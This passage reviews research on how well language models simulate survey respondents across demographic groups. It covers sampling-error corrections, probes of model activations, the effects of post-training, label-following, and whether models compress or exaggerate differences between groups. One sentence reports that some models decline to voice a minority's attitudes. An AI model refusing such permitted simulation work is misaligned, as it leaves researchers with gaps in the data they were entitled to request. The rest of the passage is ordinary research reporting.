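Judging by the raw errors, models seemed to do worst on people with unusual pairs of identities. Rennard and Xypolopoulos measured how unusual a pair is by dividing its real frequency by the frequency expected if the two identities were unrelated. The ratio was as low as 0.14 for pairs such as Republican atheists and Black Republicans, and the rarest pairs had the highest errors.

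They also had the fewest respondents, and therefore the most sampling error. For a group with n respondents, the expected miss of even a perfect model is approximately:

½ × √(2 / (πn)) × Σ √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

Here pᵢ is the share choosing option i. With four equally popular options, a perfect model would appear to be off by about 0.15 for a group of 20 respondents and 0.07 for a group of 100.

After the researchers subtracted the expected miss from each error, the errors across all pairs were no longer larger for rare combinations, but slightly larger for common ones. The error for Republican atheists fell from 0.277 to 0.178, which is below the average for typical pairs.

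This correction probably removes too much. Sampling error sometimes cancels part of a model's error instead of adding to it, and the researchers acknowledge that simple subtraction can understate the error that remains. If the squares of the two errors add, as in the formula given earlier for small samples, the error for Republican atheists would be about 0.26 instead of 0.178. Because the correction is largest for the smallest groups, it could hide a real increase in error for rare combinations. The researchers also ran a test without the correction on groups with at least 100 respondents and found no detectable relationship between rarity and error, but this test leaves out many of the rarest groups.

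The claim that people with rare combinations of group memberships are hardest to simulate has therefore lost most of its support from survey data, including the raw errors that first suggested it. It could still be true of the rarest combinations, where the human samples are too small to tell. The result also doesn't make the estimates for rare groups trustworthy, because the models' errors were well above the noise floor for both common and rare combinations.

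Sampling error cannot explain one earlier finding, because that study did not compare models with a small human sample. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, gave models personas that combined a demographic label with an opinion, such as a liberal who supports more military spending. The models wrote statements as that person, and GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported the opinion in the prompt. For political personas, 93% of the statements supported the opinion when it was typical of the group, and 76% when it was not. The gap was smaller for race (89% and 81%) and gender (83% and 78%).

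This shows that models, at least the older ones in the test, can fall back on a stereotype even when the prompt contradicts it. It is weaker evidence about how models treat rare kinds of people, because people with some unexpected opinions are common. Liu and colleagues calculate that 44.5% of Americans who identify as liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most associated with the other side.

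### Too much variety or too little

GPT-4o-mini's simulated answers were also too varied within each group, the opposite of the flattening that Wang and colleagues found in free-text answers. Rennard and Xypolopoulos measured variety by entropy, which is highest when every option is equally popular. The model's entropy was too high by 0.18 for groups defined by one identity and by 0.23 for groups defined by three. On a question with two options, an excess of 0.18 would turn an 80–20 split into a 58–42 split. About half of the excess arose because the model assigned 5.1% of people to "refused", compared with 0.7% in the real surveys.

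Both results can be correct because the studies measured different things. Wang and colleagues compared separate written answers, while Rennard and Xypolopoulos asked for a whole distribution at once, which lets a model hedge by giving every option a substantial share. A model might exaggerate disagreement about immigration when it estimates the share of each answer, yet give nearly the same reasons every time it writes as a group member.

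Other studies of closed questions show that Rennard and Xypolopoulos's conclusion, that flattening happens between groups and not within them, is too general. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested four small models on questions from two US surveys and the World Values Survey. Three of the models gave too little variety, with two answers to the same prompt matching 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two human answers did. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) also found too little variety within political parties when models answered as one person at a time. The direction of the error seems to depend on the model and the method as well as the type of question.

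### Whether richer personas would help

The evidence that models fail to account for a second identity comes from demographic labels and closed questions, in English, about the United States. People gave the real answers between 2017 and 2021, but the prompts did not specify a year, so some of the measured error may reflect opinions that have changed since. This matters less for the comparisons between one identity and two, which depend on how a model's errors relate to each other.

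Simulations based on more than demographic labels might behave differently. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) tested whether simulated people agreed more with the person they represented or with a prediction from that person's age, gender, race, ideology and party. Simulations based on personas leaned toward the demographic prediction by 15.6 points, while those that combined an interview with survey answers leaned toward the real person by 3.6 points.

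Adding more details to a persona does not reliably help, however. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which irrelevant details, such as a favorite color, cut performance by up to 30 percentage points. In another study it cites, a person's three most relevant past opinions worked as well as demographics, ideology and 16 randomly chosen opinions together. A Black Republican's answers to related questions may therefore improve an estimate more than a third demographic label would, but neither study tested whether a persona built from those answers preserves the influence of both identities.

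## Whether the model lacks the knowledge or fails to use it

A model that misestimates a group's views may have too little information about the group, or may have the information but not use it when answering. Researchers can't tell which from the answers alone, so they have begun to examine the numbers a model computes while producing an answer, and to compare the same model before and after post-training.

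### Three claims about what a model knows

People who say that a model "knows" what groups think may mean one of three things, and *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) argues that mixing them up has kept the debate about synthetic respondents unresolved. The weakest claim is that a researcher can read a group's opinions from the model's internal numbers. A stronger claim is that the model also places groups close together or far apart according to how much their opinions actually differ. The third claim, which matters most to pollsters, is that the model uses this information when it answers.

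The weakest claim can be true of a model even if the others are not. Suppose 52% of group A, 50% of group B and 48% of group C favor a policy. If a researcher reads 47%, 50% and 53% from the model, each estimate is within 5 points of the true figure, but the groups are in reverse order.

The remedy depends on which claim fails. If a group's opinions are missing from the model, no prompt will bring them out, so the model needs more text from the group or the researcher needs answers from real members. If the model has the opinions but arranges the groups wrongly, training it on measured differences between groups is more promising than adding more text of the same kind. If the arrangement is right but the answers don't reflect it, asking differently may be enough. The first case is hard to establish because information that one method fails to find may still be in the model in another form.

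### Reading opinions from the model's activations

A language model passes a prompt through a stack of layers, and each layer produces thousands of numbers called activations. The last step, the unembedding, turns the final activations into a probability for each possible next word. To find out what the activations contain, researchers train a probe, a small statistical model that predicts something from them, without changing the language model.

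In *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, Jahanparast, Hong and Chang (2026) trained probes to predict the survey answers of 22 demographic groups. The probes' estimates were 52% to 66% closer to the real answers than the models' own answer probabilities. The probes were competitive with retraining the model on survey data and used nearly 300 times less computation.

The researchers traced the gap to the unembedding. According to a summary of the paper on the website Paper Notes, which lists three small open models, the probes improved quickly up to about layer 15 of 32 and did not get worse in later layers. The information therefore reaches the end of the model. When the researchers retrained only the unembedding of Llama-3.1-8B, the model's error fell by 62% on questions with two options and 46% on questions with three, which closed nearly the whole gap.

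This is good evidence that answer probabilities understate what these models contain, but weaker evidence that the models contain accurate information about how groups differ. Both the probes and the retrained unembedding learned from real survey answers, so they could have improved by learning how people in general respond to surveys, for instance that it is very rare for 99% of a group to choose the same option. Correcting estimates that put nearly everyone on one option would bring them closer to the real answers for every group, even if the corrected estimates were identical for all groups.

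In another experiment, Jahanparast and colleagues tested whether information about groups affects a model's answers. They looked for features that were active almost only when the prompt named a particular group, and found them in the attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from one place in the text to another. Replacing one group's features with another's closed, on average, 44% of the gap between the model's answers for the two groups. For a switch from people without a high school diploma to college graduates, it closed 94%. This shows that the answers depend on these features. But the target was the model's own answer for the second group, not that group's real answer, so a model that reliably gave a stereotyped answer for each group would pass the same test.

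*Reading Between the Tokens* (Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to vote choice in six national elections, using seven models. The models' activations sometimes predicted votes better than their outputs did, but not always.

### Comparing the model's arrangement of groups with Pew's

Robbani tested the stronger claim, about arrangement, on 169 groups that combine two attributes, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29. Each group had at least 30 respondents in Pew's surveys. For each pair of groups of the same type, Robbani calculated the average Wasserstein distance between their real answers across up to 300 questions.

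Robbani then gave Mistral-7B, a small open base model (one without post-training), a short description of each group, in four wordings and with no survey question. He measured how far apart the groups' activations were and used a rank correlation to compare these distances with the ones in Pew's data. The correlation is 1 if both sets of distances rank the pairs of groups in the same order, and about 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

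Robbani made this comparison at 1,089 places in the model, 1,024 of them attention heads. With so many heads, some will match by luck, so reporting only the best one would exaggerate the match. Even with the group labels shuffled, the best head reached a simple threshold about one time in 20, and that threshold ranged from 0.34 to 0.46 depending on the type of group. Robbani therefore chose the best head using part of the data and scored it on the rest.

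| Attributes that define the groups | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.59–0.63 |
| Education and income | 0.58–0.63 |
| Religion and party | 0.50–0.52 |
| Race and party | 0.41–0.52 |
| Race and ideology | 0.30–0.41 |
| Race and religion | 0.21–0.32 |

Sampling error in the surveys does not explain the low scores for race, since simulated repeats gave almost identical distances. Some of the high scores may have a trivial explanation, because the labels for education and income are naturally ordered and groups with similar labels tend to have similar opinions. After Robbani allowed for the similarity of the words, the correlation at one closely studied head fell from 0.67 to 0.35 for education and income. For race and religion, it was only 0.23 and no longer statistically significant.

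The pattern was similar in Qwen3-8B and in two versions of it that other researchers trained to simulate people. Again, five of the six types showed a significant match, and race with religion did not. The extra training, which included 10 billion words and word fragments of text about human behavior, barely changed the arrangement. So more text is not enough by itself, although this text was not chosen to cover minorities.

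Two further results count against the explanation that the model simply lacks knowledge about race and religion. The best head's correlation for these groups was 0.16 with one wording of the description and 0.45 with another. When Robbani added a survey question to the prompt, the correlation at the closely studied head rose from 0.33 to 0.49 for race and religion but fell from 0.67 to 0.10 for education and income. Race with religion had the best arrangement of the six in the setting where a model actually answers surveys.

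### Whether the answers use that information

To test whether the model uses this information when it answers, Robbani replaced the whole identity in the prompt with another one. Naming the right group instead of a different one brought Mistral-7B's estimate only about 0.004 closer to the right group's real answers, which is under 2% of the average error of about 0.37. On one question, the real answers of people aged 18 to 29 and people aged 50 to 64 differed by 11 points, while the model's answers for the two groups differed by 1.7.

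The average error is a strict standard for judging how much the model's answers change between groups, because it includes mistakes the model makes about everyone. If two groups' real answers differ by 0.10, a model that reproduced the difference perfectly would change its answer by 0.10, which is only 27% of an average error of 0.37. But a change of 0.004 would be tiny even compared with 0.10.

Robbani also copied activations from a prompt about one group into a prompt about another, and checked whether the answers moved toward the second group's real answers, a stricter target than Jahanparast and colleagues used. Copying all 32 heads in layer 11 had a clear effect only for race and ideology, one of the types of group the model arranges worst. No layer had a clear effect for education and income, one of the best-arranged types. A good internal arrangement therefore does not mean that the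 answers rely on it. However, the test covered only six types of group in one model and could miss information stored in several layers at once.

Copying a single head was even less reliable. For race and religion, it made the answers less accurate in all 12 pairs of groups that Robbani tried, so adjusting a promising part of a model by hand could make estimates for minorities worse.

These results depend on Robbani's method of reading answers from the probabilities of the option letters. Meister and colleagues had already found that this method performs much worse than asking the model for shares. Robbani also used it to check a post-trained version of Mistral-7B. Swapping the identity moved that model's answers by 3.9% of their error, compared with 3.2% for the base model on the same questions. The post-trained model's errors were nearly twice as large as the base model's, but its small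 changes were more often in the right direction.

### What the probe recovers

If the model has the information but doesn't use it in its answers, reading it directly from the model's activations should give better estimates. Robbani trained a probe on a single attention head, leaving out one group at a time, and at first sight this helped. The probe's estimates for the omitted group were 21% to 31% closer to the survey results than the model's answers were.

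However, the probe had learned from other groups' real answers to the same questions, and those answers alone predict a group's views well. For groups defined by age and party, the model's answers were off by 0.300 and Robbani's best probe by 0.211, while the average of the other groups' real answers was off by only 0.133. This average is similar to the survey-average baseline that beat the models in Ratto's test. Anyone with enough data to train the probe could get a better estimate by averaging those answers instead.

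The probe was also poor at telling groups apart. Robbani ranked the groups on each question and compared the ranking with the real one. A probe that used the whole layer had an average correlation of 0.02 to 0.07, slightly below the 0.06 to 0.11 for the model's own answers. Rankings from two surveys of the same size would correlate at 0.81 to 0.86.

This can be true even though the model arranges many groups fairly well. The arrangement reflects an average over hundreds of questions, and the distance between two groups doesn't show which way they differ on any one question. A model could correctly place young Democrats far from older Republicans overall without containing any information about which group is more worried about crime.

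Jahanparast and colleagues gave their probes a harder test in one respect. The test questions were not in the training data, so the probes could not have succeeded by learning the average answers to those questions. But as Robbani points out, the study compared each group's estimate only with that group's own answers, so it does not show whether the probes ranked the groups correctly.

### Before and after post-training

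If post-training causes models to disregard minority identities, developers could fix the problem without collecting more text. Rennard and Xypolopoulos had found that models neglected race and religion when prompts gave two identities, and they tested whether post-training was the cause. They gave the base version of Llama-3.1-8B a database of survey records to complete, with two filled-in examples about weather forecasts and commuting. Next they gave the post-trained version the same text, and then an ordinary chat prompt.

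The base model already kept race 10.8 percentage points less often than its real importance warranted. Post-training changed this shortfall by 0.6 points, and the chat format did not change it. For religion, the base model's shortfall was 5.3 points, and neither step changed it by more than 0.6 points. The margin of error for the effect of post-training on race was about 4 points, so the test could have missed a small effect but not one as large as the shortfall. Mistral-7B showed the same pattern in a smaller test, with shortfalls of 7.3 points for race and 3.6 points for religion before post-training.

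Rennard and Xypolopoulos infer that the neglect reflects norms in the training text. Their results rule out post-training as the main cause in these two models but don't establish what is. The models choose between identities almost at random, which could produce the same shortfall before and after post-training, whatever the training text contained about race.

In this test, the base model's estimates for different groups, such as Black and White adults, differed by 0.19 to 0.23 on average, while the real groups differed by 0.07 to 0.15. Some of that variation in the estimates is random, since even repeated runs of GPT-4o-mini with the same prompt differed by about 0.12. Still, Robbani's finding that answer probabilities barely changed with identity may not hold for the shares a model states.

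### Speaking as a group and predicting its answers

Post-training affects how well a model speaks as a member of a group much more than how well it estimates the group's views. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 economic questions that Pew asked in 2019. In the emulation task, the model gave interview answers in its own words as one member of a group, and another language model sorted the answers into Pew's four options. In the estimation task, the model stated the share of the group that would choose each option. The table shows the average total variation distance from the real answers, for the public as a whole and six groups.

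| | Emulation: base | Emulation: post-trained | Estimation: base | Estimation: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo-3, 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo-3, 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Base models were much better at emulation, and post-trained models were better at estimation in two of the three pairs. The post-trained Olmo-3 32B can state a distribution that is off by 0.185, but when it answers as individual people, the distribution of their answers is off by 0.427. A lack of information can't explain that difference, since the model and the groups are the same.

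The base models' advantage depends partly on what they are compared with. Guessing equal shares for every option scored 0.271, about the same as the base models' emulation. The base models did better on the Wasserstein distance, beating equal shares in 20 of 21 tests, so their wrong answers were usually close to the right ones.

Post-training also widened the differences between groups, from about 70% of their real size in the base models' interviews to about twice their real size in the post-trained models'. The base models also better reproduced which groups differed most. So the post-trained models did use the identity in the prompt, but they exaggerated its effect. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model answers as an assistant imitating a person, which narrows the range of answers. They did not test this, and they note that post-training may simply make all output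 less varied.

The six groups were Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, upper-income people and Protestants. None is a racial minority or economically disadvantaged, so the study can't show whether post-training affects minorities more. Post-training also doesn't always improve estimation. In the test by Amin and colleagues, it generally made Ministral 3's estimates more biased. Some models also decline to voice a minority's attitudes, which leaves gaps in the simulated answers regardless of what information the model contains.

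*Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) draws a similar contrast between a model's answer probabilities, which it calls behavior, and the shares the model states, which it calls knowledge. Three large open models answered World Values Survey questions as people from 66 countries and regions. The two measures disagreed about the most likely answer on 37% of the questions. On an agreement scale from 0 to 1, the stated shares scored 0.843 to 0.875 and the answer probabilities 0.765 to 0.804.

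Most of that advantage came from the spread of the answers. The two methods were about equally accurate when scored only on the most likely answer. The answer probabilities put too much weight on one option, while the stated shares were slightly more even than real opinion. Calling the stated shares "knowledge" is therefore generous, because a model that spreads its estimates across the options on every question will often score well even if it has little knowledge of the group.

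Mongolia's result shows how misleading such a score can be. When the prompt named no country, OLMo-3.1-32B's estimated shares matched only one of the 66 countries and regions more closely than Mongolia, although its training data contained almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers were spread almost evenly across the options, so an evenly spread guess happened to fit them. A good score for a minority group with little training text could arise the same way.

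Liu, Kaneko and Chu propose mixing the two distributions in a way that keeps the model's most likely answer. On average across six models, this raised agreement with that answer from 72% to 96%, but it also increased the distance from real opinion from 0.288 to 0.338. The mixture is useful for predicting a model's answers, but the stated shares alone were more accurate for estimating a group's views.

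### How much of the failure comes from scarce data

These studies don't show what percentage of the error comes from each cause, but they do suggest which kinds of error each cause produces. Errors that affect every group, such as answers that are far too uniform, come largely from how the model turns information into answers. In small open models, retraining the last step or asking the model what share of a group holds each view removes a large part of these errors without any new text about minorities.

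Errors in how groups differ on a particular question are harder to attribute to the model failing to use what it knows, because Robbani's probe could not recover the order of the groups either. The information may be missing, or it may be in a form that a simple probe can't read. Scarce text could be one reason, but the probe also failed for groups defined by age, education and party, many of which are large and widely discussed. Scarcity is a more plausible explanation for race and religion, where the arrangement was weakest in most tests. Even there, a strong alternative explanation is that writers tend not to mention their race, which could have the same effect.

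There is much less evidence about closed models. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not release their leading models' activations or base versions, so outside researchers can't train probes on them or measure what post-training changed. The probe studies by Robbani and by Jahanparast and colleagues used models with seven or eight billion parameters (the values learned in training), which are far less capable than today's leading systems. Grief-Albert and colleagues could test Claude Opus 4.6 only on estimation, where its average error of 0.142 was the lowest in the study. This result shows that a leading closed model can give fairly accurate shares for large, well-documented groups, but it doesn't show whether the remaining errors come from missing information.

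Researchers using closed models can still try several ways of asking about the same groups. If the estimates improve when the model estimates the percentage of a group that holds each view, instead of answering as individual members, at least part of the problem was how the question was asked. If every method puts the groups in the same wrong order, better prompts are unlikely to help, and researchers will need answers from the groups themselves.

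## Differences between groups that are too small, too large or copied from the label

Survey reports often compare groups, for example by stating which ones worry most about paying their bills. A model's estimates can be fairly accurate for every group and still get such comparisons wrong. Some researchers find that models tend to make groups too similar, while others find that models tend to make them too different.

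### Three ways to get a difference wrong

Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another support a policy, a difference of 20 points. In compression, the model makes the difference too small, for example by estimating 53% and 47%, which are 6 points apart, or 0.3 times the real difference. In exaggeration, it makes the difference too large. Estimates of 75% and 25% are 50 points apart, 2.5 times the real difference. In a reversal, the model puts the wrong group ahead, for example by estimating 45% and 55%.

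Errors of only a few points can reverse a close comparison, for example by turning 52% and 48% into 49% and 51%. But if a model's estimates are 20 points too high for both groups, the estimated difference between the groups is still correct.

*Population Fidelity* (Da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three imaginary models and three groups of equal size, whose average positions on a scale from 0 to 10 are 4, 5 and 6. One model gives every group the same answers. Another moves the averages of the outer groups to about 3.3 and 6.7. The third swaps the answers of two groups. All three models match the answers of the whole population exactly and score about 0.93 out of 1 for average accuracy within groups. Only a comparison between the groups shows that the models make different mistakes.

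### What a person's own profile adds

In *Necessary for What?*, Aspen Wang, Shan and Ku tested which group differences synthetic respondents reproduce and where those differences come from. They used answers from 1,000 respondents to a 2019 Pew survey on economic inequality and 1,513 US respondents to a 2023 International Social Survey Programme (ISSP) survey on national identity. For each of 90 questions, a model received eight of a person's answers to other questions and estimated the probability that the person would choose each possible answer.

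The researchers then varied the demographic profile in the prompt, using the person's own 15 recorded characteristics, those of a randomly chosen respondent, or only the country. For the Pew survey, they also tried profiles from census records and computer-generated personas, neither of which described the respondent. Eleven open models answered both surveys. Three commercial models, GPT-4.1, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5, answered only the Pew questions.

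As a benchmark, the researchers trained a simple statistical model on other respondents' answers to the same questions and gave it the same information about each person. This benchmark shows how much a predictor could learn from that information, but it can't be built for a question that nobody has answered.

The analysis covered 1,281 group differences in the Pew survey and 1,268 in the ISSP survey. Each was at least 5 points and too large for sampling error to explain easily. A model counted as reproducing a difference if its answers showed one that met the same standard and went in the same direction.

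The person's own profile helped most with comparisons between groups. In the Pew survey, it raised the share of differences that the median open model reproduced from 22.6% to 41.8%. It cut the median model's error in predicting individuals by only 3% in the Pew survey and 1% in the ISSP survey. Without a profile, estimates for the whole sample were 22 to 51 points from the real answers, and adding a profile typically improved them by less than a point.

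Most of that small improvement did not require a correct profile. For the open models, a stranger's profile improved whole-sample estimates about as much as the person's own. For group comparisons, though, a stranger's profile was worse than no profile, cutting the share of differences the models reproduced to 11.6%. The share was 13% with census profiles and 18% with computer-generated personas.

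### The regrouping test

A model could combine a person's profile with their earlier answers, or it could mostly give the answer it associates with the label (label-following). Both can produce the right difference between groups, so the researchers used the randomly assigned profiles to tell them apart.

A prompt could combine a low-income person's real earlier answers with a high-income profile. If models rely on the earlier answers, differences between income groups should appear when researchers sort the simulated answers by people's real incomes. If models follow the profile's income label, the differences should appear when researchers sort by the incomes shown in the prompts.

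The median model mostly followed the label. Its answers reproduced 36% of the real differences in the Pew survey and 25% in the ISSP survey when sorted by the profile shown, but only 12% in each when sorted by people's real characteristics. For example, people with incomes of $100,000 or more were 45 points more likely than those earning $30,000 to $50,000 to own stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside a retirement account. The median model's answers differed by 51 points between the two incomes shown, but by only 2 points between people who really had those incomes.

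The test may be somewhat unfair, because a wrong profile contradicts the person's earlier answers, and a sensible predictor might trust a stated income over hints about it. The statistical benchmark also followed the label, but it drew more on the person's answers than the models did. When the researchers sorted predictions by people's real characteristics, the benchmark reproduced 27% of the Pew differences between groups, compared with 12% for the median model. In the ISSP survey, it reproduced 15%, only slightly more than the models did.

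In another test, without contradictory prompts, the researchers gave seven models people's own profiles and no earlier answers. The median model reproduced 40.4% of the Pew differences, and adding eight earlier answers raised this only to 41.8%.

A common way to validate synthetic respondents is to check whether they reproduce known differences between groups, but label-following makes this check less informative. Of the differences that models reproduced with the correct profiles, 80% in the Pew survey and 57% in the ISSP survey also appeared with random profiles when answers were grouped by the profile the model was shown. Synthetic respondents could therefore pass much of this check even if nearly every one of them had someone else's profile. Failing the check is still a clear warning, but passing it may only show that the model has learned what people associate with each label, which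 it has probably learned best for differences that are already well known. Passing is therefore weak evidence that the model will answer a new question correctly.

### Circumstances survive better than attitudes

Even when given people's own profiles, the models usually made groups too similar. In both surveys, the median model's differences between groups were about a fifth of their real size. When results from the eleven open models were pooled, about one in nine of the differences that the models clearly showed were in the wrong direction.

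The models reproduced differences in people's circumstances better than differences in their attitudes. The researchers sorted the Pew questions into 15 about circumstances, such as debts and savings, and 48 about attitudes, such as what the government should do. The median model reproduced 76% of the differences in circumstances but only 22% of those in attitudes. The benchmark reproduced 92% and 77%, so differences in attitudes were harder to predict but still largely predictable. The gap remained among differences of at least 20 points, where the median model reproduced 92% of those in circumstances and 34% of those in attitudes, so the size of the differences does not explain it.

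The table shows the share of real differences in the Pew survey that the eleven open models reproduced, pooled across models.

| Groups compared by | Circumstances | Attitudes | Attitudes, statistical benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious affiliation | 58% | 18% | 77% |
| Religious attendance | 30% | 20% | 80% |
| Age | 59% | 23% | 82% |
| Income | 83% | 42% | 83% |
| Race or ethnicity | 82% | 46% | 86% |

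In one of the researchers' examples, White respondents were 20 points more likely than Black respondents to reject economic inequality as a federal priority, but seven of the eleven models put the two groups within 5 points of each other. In another, Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for providing an adequate retirement income, but seven models estimated that atheists were more likely to say this. By contrast, all eleven models reproduced the difference in retirement account ownership between income groups.

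The models reproduced comparisons of attitudes by race more often than any other comparison of attitudes in the table, so the example about Black and White respondents is not typical. The weakest results were for religion in the Pew survey and ethnic origin in the ISSP survey. The median model kept almost none of the size of the differences in attitudes between religious groups, or of differences of any kind between ethnic origins. Almost half of the differences by ethnic origin that the models clearly showed were in the wrong direction. For instance, six models would lead a researcher to conclude that Americans of Mexican origin consider American ancestry less important to being truly American than those of English origin do, when the survey found the opposite.

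Two small models, OLMo 3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, produced more than half of all the reversals in the Pew survey. GPT-6.1 Terra reversed only about 1% of the differences, but it still missed 41%. Larger and newer models may therefore rarely reverse differences but still miss many.

### The privacy cost of a profile

Putting a real person's profile into a prompt may also make that person identifiable. In the survey's public file, 0.1% of the Pew respondents had a unique combination of region, sex, age group and education, 18% had a unique combination of the eight earlier answers, and 90% were unique when the four characteristics and eight answers were combined. This doesn't reveal anyone's name, and the typical respondent shares the four characteristics with about 1.5 million US adults. But someone who already knew several of a person's answers could use the combination to find the rest of that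 person's record.

The researchers suggest leaving the profile out when only whole-population estimates are needed, and otherwise including only the characteristics that define the groups being compared. Estimates get worse for the groups whose characteristics are left out. When the researchers dropped religion and four other fields from the Pew profile, the share of religious differences that the median model reproduced fell from 23% to 13%. Disclosing the profile also produced some of the least accurate comparisons when the groups were defined by religion or ethnic origin, which European data protection law treats as especially sensitive.

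### Twins built from 500 answers

Eight answers may be too few to show a model how a person differs from others with the same profile. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave models US adults' answers to over 500 questions about demographics, personality, thinking skills and economic choices, to create a digital twin of each person. They then ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of those people and compared each person's answers with their twin's. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or apply for a job.

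The extra answers helped only a little. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random answers scored 0.629, the full twins, built with GPT-4.1, scored 0.748. Twins given only demographics scored 0.746, and a model given nothing about the person scored 0.734. The full twins were better at telling people apart, but their answers correlated only weakly with the real ones (0.20, compared with 0.15 for the demographic twins).

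Peng and colleagues describe five distortions:

- **Too little individuality.** The twins' answers varied too little, and were closer to those of a model that knew nothing about the person than to the person's own.
- **Stereotyping.** A full twin's answers were closer to those of its demographic version than to those of the person.
- **Representation bias.** The twins were more accurate for some kinds of people than for others.
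- **Ideological bias.** The twins trusted both people and technology more than the participants did, and were more accepting of hiring by algorithm.
- **Excessive rationality.** The twins tended to show perfect knowledge on questions with a correct answer.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the average distance was 0.132 between the full and demographic twins and 0.252 between the full twins and the people. This gap is weaker evidence of stereotyping than it looks, because some of it would exist even without stereotyping. Both versions of a twin come from the same model, which makes their answers alike, while people's answers vary from one occasion to the next.

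The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. If twins tend to give middling answers, that alone could make them more accurate for people with moderate views. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* suggests a partial explanation for the gap by education. When its participants answered the same questions again two weeks later, their consistency also differed by education, by 3.5 points between the most and least consistent groups. The gap in accuracy between education groups was 6.9 points for simulations based on demographics and 2.7 points for those based on interviews and survey answers. But richer information did not clearly reduce the gap by race, and interviews alone widened it by 1.8 points.

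### The right amount of difference between the wrong groups

Da Silva and colleagues developed a score that separates three requirements. Accuracy measures how close each group's simulated answers are to its real ones. Adaptability compares the typical distance between simulated groups with the typical distance between real groups:

adaptability ratio = median distance between simulated groups / median distance between real groups

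A ratio below 1 indicates compression, and one above 1 indicates exaggeration. Structure measures whether the same groups are alike or different in both sets of answers, using a rank correlation like Robbani's. The overall score is the geometric mean of the three components, so a model that scores zero on any one of them scores zero overall.

They applied this to the World Values Survey data from the original study of machine bias, which covers happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and social trust in five countries. The data contain up to 687 narrow groups, defined by country, survey year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. Across 164 combinations of model, question and method, some of which used models with extra training, median accuracy was 0.83 but median structure was only 0.06. In 157 of the 164 combinations, giving every group the same average answer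 was at least as accurate as the model.

Models without extra training made the differences between groups too small in 43 of 52 results and too large in the other nine. Only one of those nine had a structure correlation above 0.1. Making a model respond more strongly to identity would therefore not be enough, because it could add differences between the wrong groups.

Sampling error probably explains some of these poor results. Some groups contain only about 20 respondents, which makes the real groups look more different than they are and scrambles the ranking of the distances between them. A model could then appear to compress the differences and get their structure wrong even if it was fairly accurate. Sampling error is less able to explain why the models did worse than the simple average, although that average comes from the same survey's human answers.

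### Why other studies find exaggeration

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion after testing four models on the General Social Survey and the World Values Survey. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. When the researchers used the simulated answers to choose which group a company should target, the differences between groups were two to four times too large, and the chosen group was wrong in 50% to 72% of cases.

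Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure differences. The share of variation that a group label explains depends on the variety within groups as well as the distance between their averages. Suppose two equally large groups average 4 and 6 on a ten-point scale, with a standard deviation of 2 within each group. The label explains 20% of the variation. If a model gives averages of 4.5 and 5.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group, the label explains 50%, even though the model has halved the difference between the groups. A model that understates the variety within groups can therefore appear to exaggerate the differences between them.

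This can't account for all the exaggeration. *Answering the persona, not the person* simulated 14,000 people from 28 European countries and measured variation in people's and models' answers on the same human scale, which removes the effect of flattening. Differences between profiles still produced 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the models' answers as in people's. The profiles included personal values, which influenced the models more than real people, while country influenced the models less than it did people. A model could therefore exaggerate differences between people with different values while understating differences between countries.

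The choice of characteristics also matters. Some of the clearest exaggeration involves politics. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much variation in the models' answers as in people's, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans was also too wide. *Necessary for What?* found strongly compressed differences between groups, but its profiles included neither party nor ideology. Including them might have changed the results considerably.

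The way researchers collect a model's answers can make differences between groups look too large or too small. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another favor a policy. If the model gives every person their group's most likely answer, the shares become 100% and 0%, which greatly exaggerates the difference. If the real shares are 90% and 60%, both become 100% and the difference disappears. This could exaggerate differences on questions where the two groups' majorities disagree, as Democrats' and Republicans' often do, and shrink them where the majorities agree. It may also be one reason Pew's digital twins exaggerated differences.

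Compression can also occur because a model generates the same opinion whatever the profile. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, asked three models to generate opinions for different kinds of people. On half of the 16 questions, the opinions all took the same side, such as supporting video surveillance in public places. This suggests that some compression begins before a model chooses a survey answer, though the study simulated only 100 people.

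The size of the estimated differences also varies greatly between models. With the same Pew questions and prompts, the median difference between groups was 0.01 times its real size for Qwen2.5 7B but 0.85 times for Gemma 4 31B. Larger models in the same family usually produced larger differences, which were closer to the real ones. But Chen and colleagues found that their most capable models exaggerated differences at least as much as their smallest one, so a more capable model may make the differences too large.

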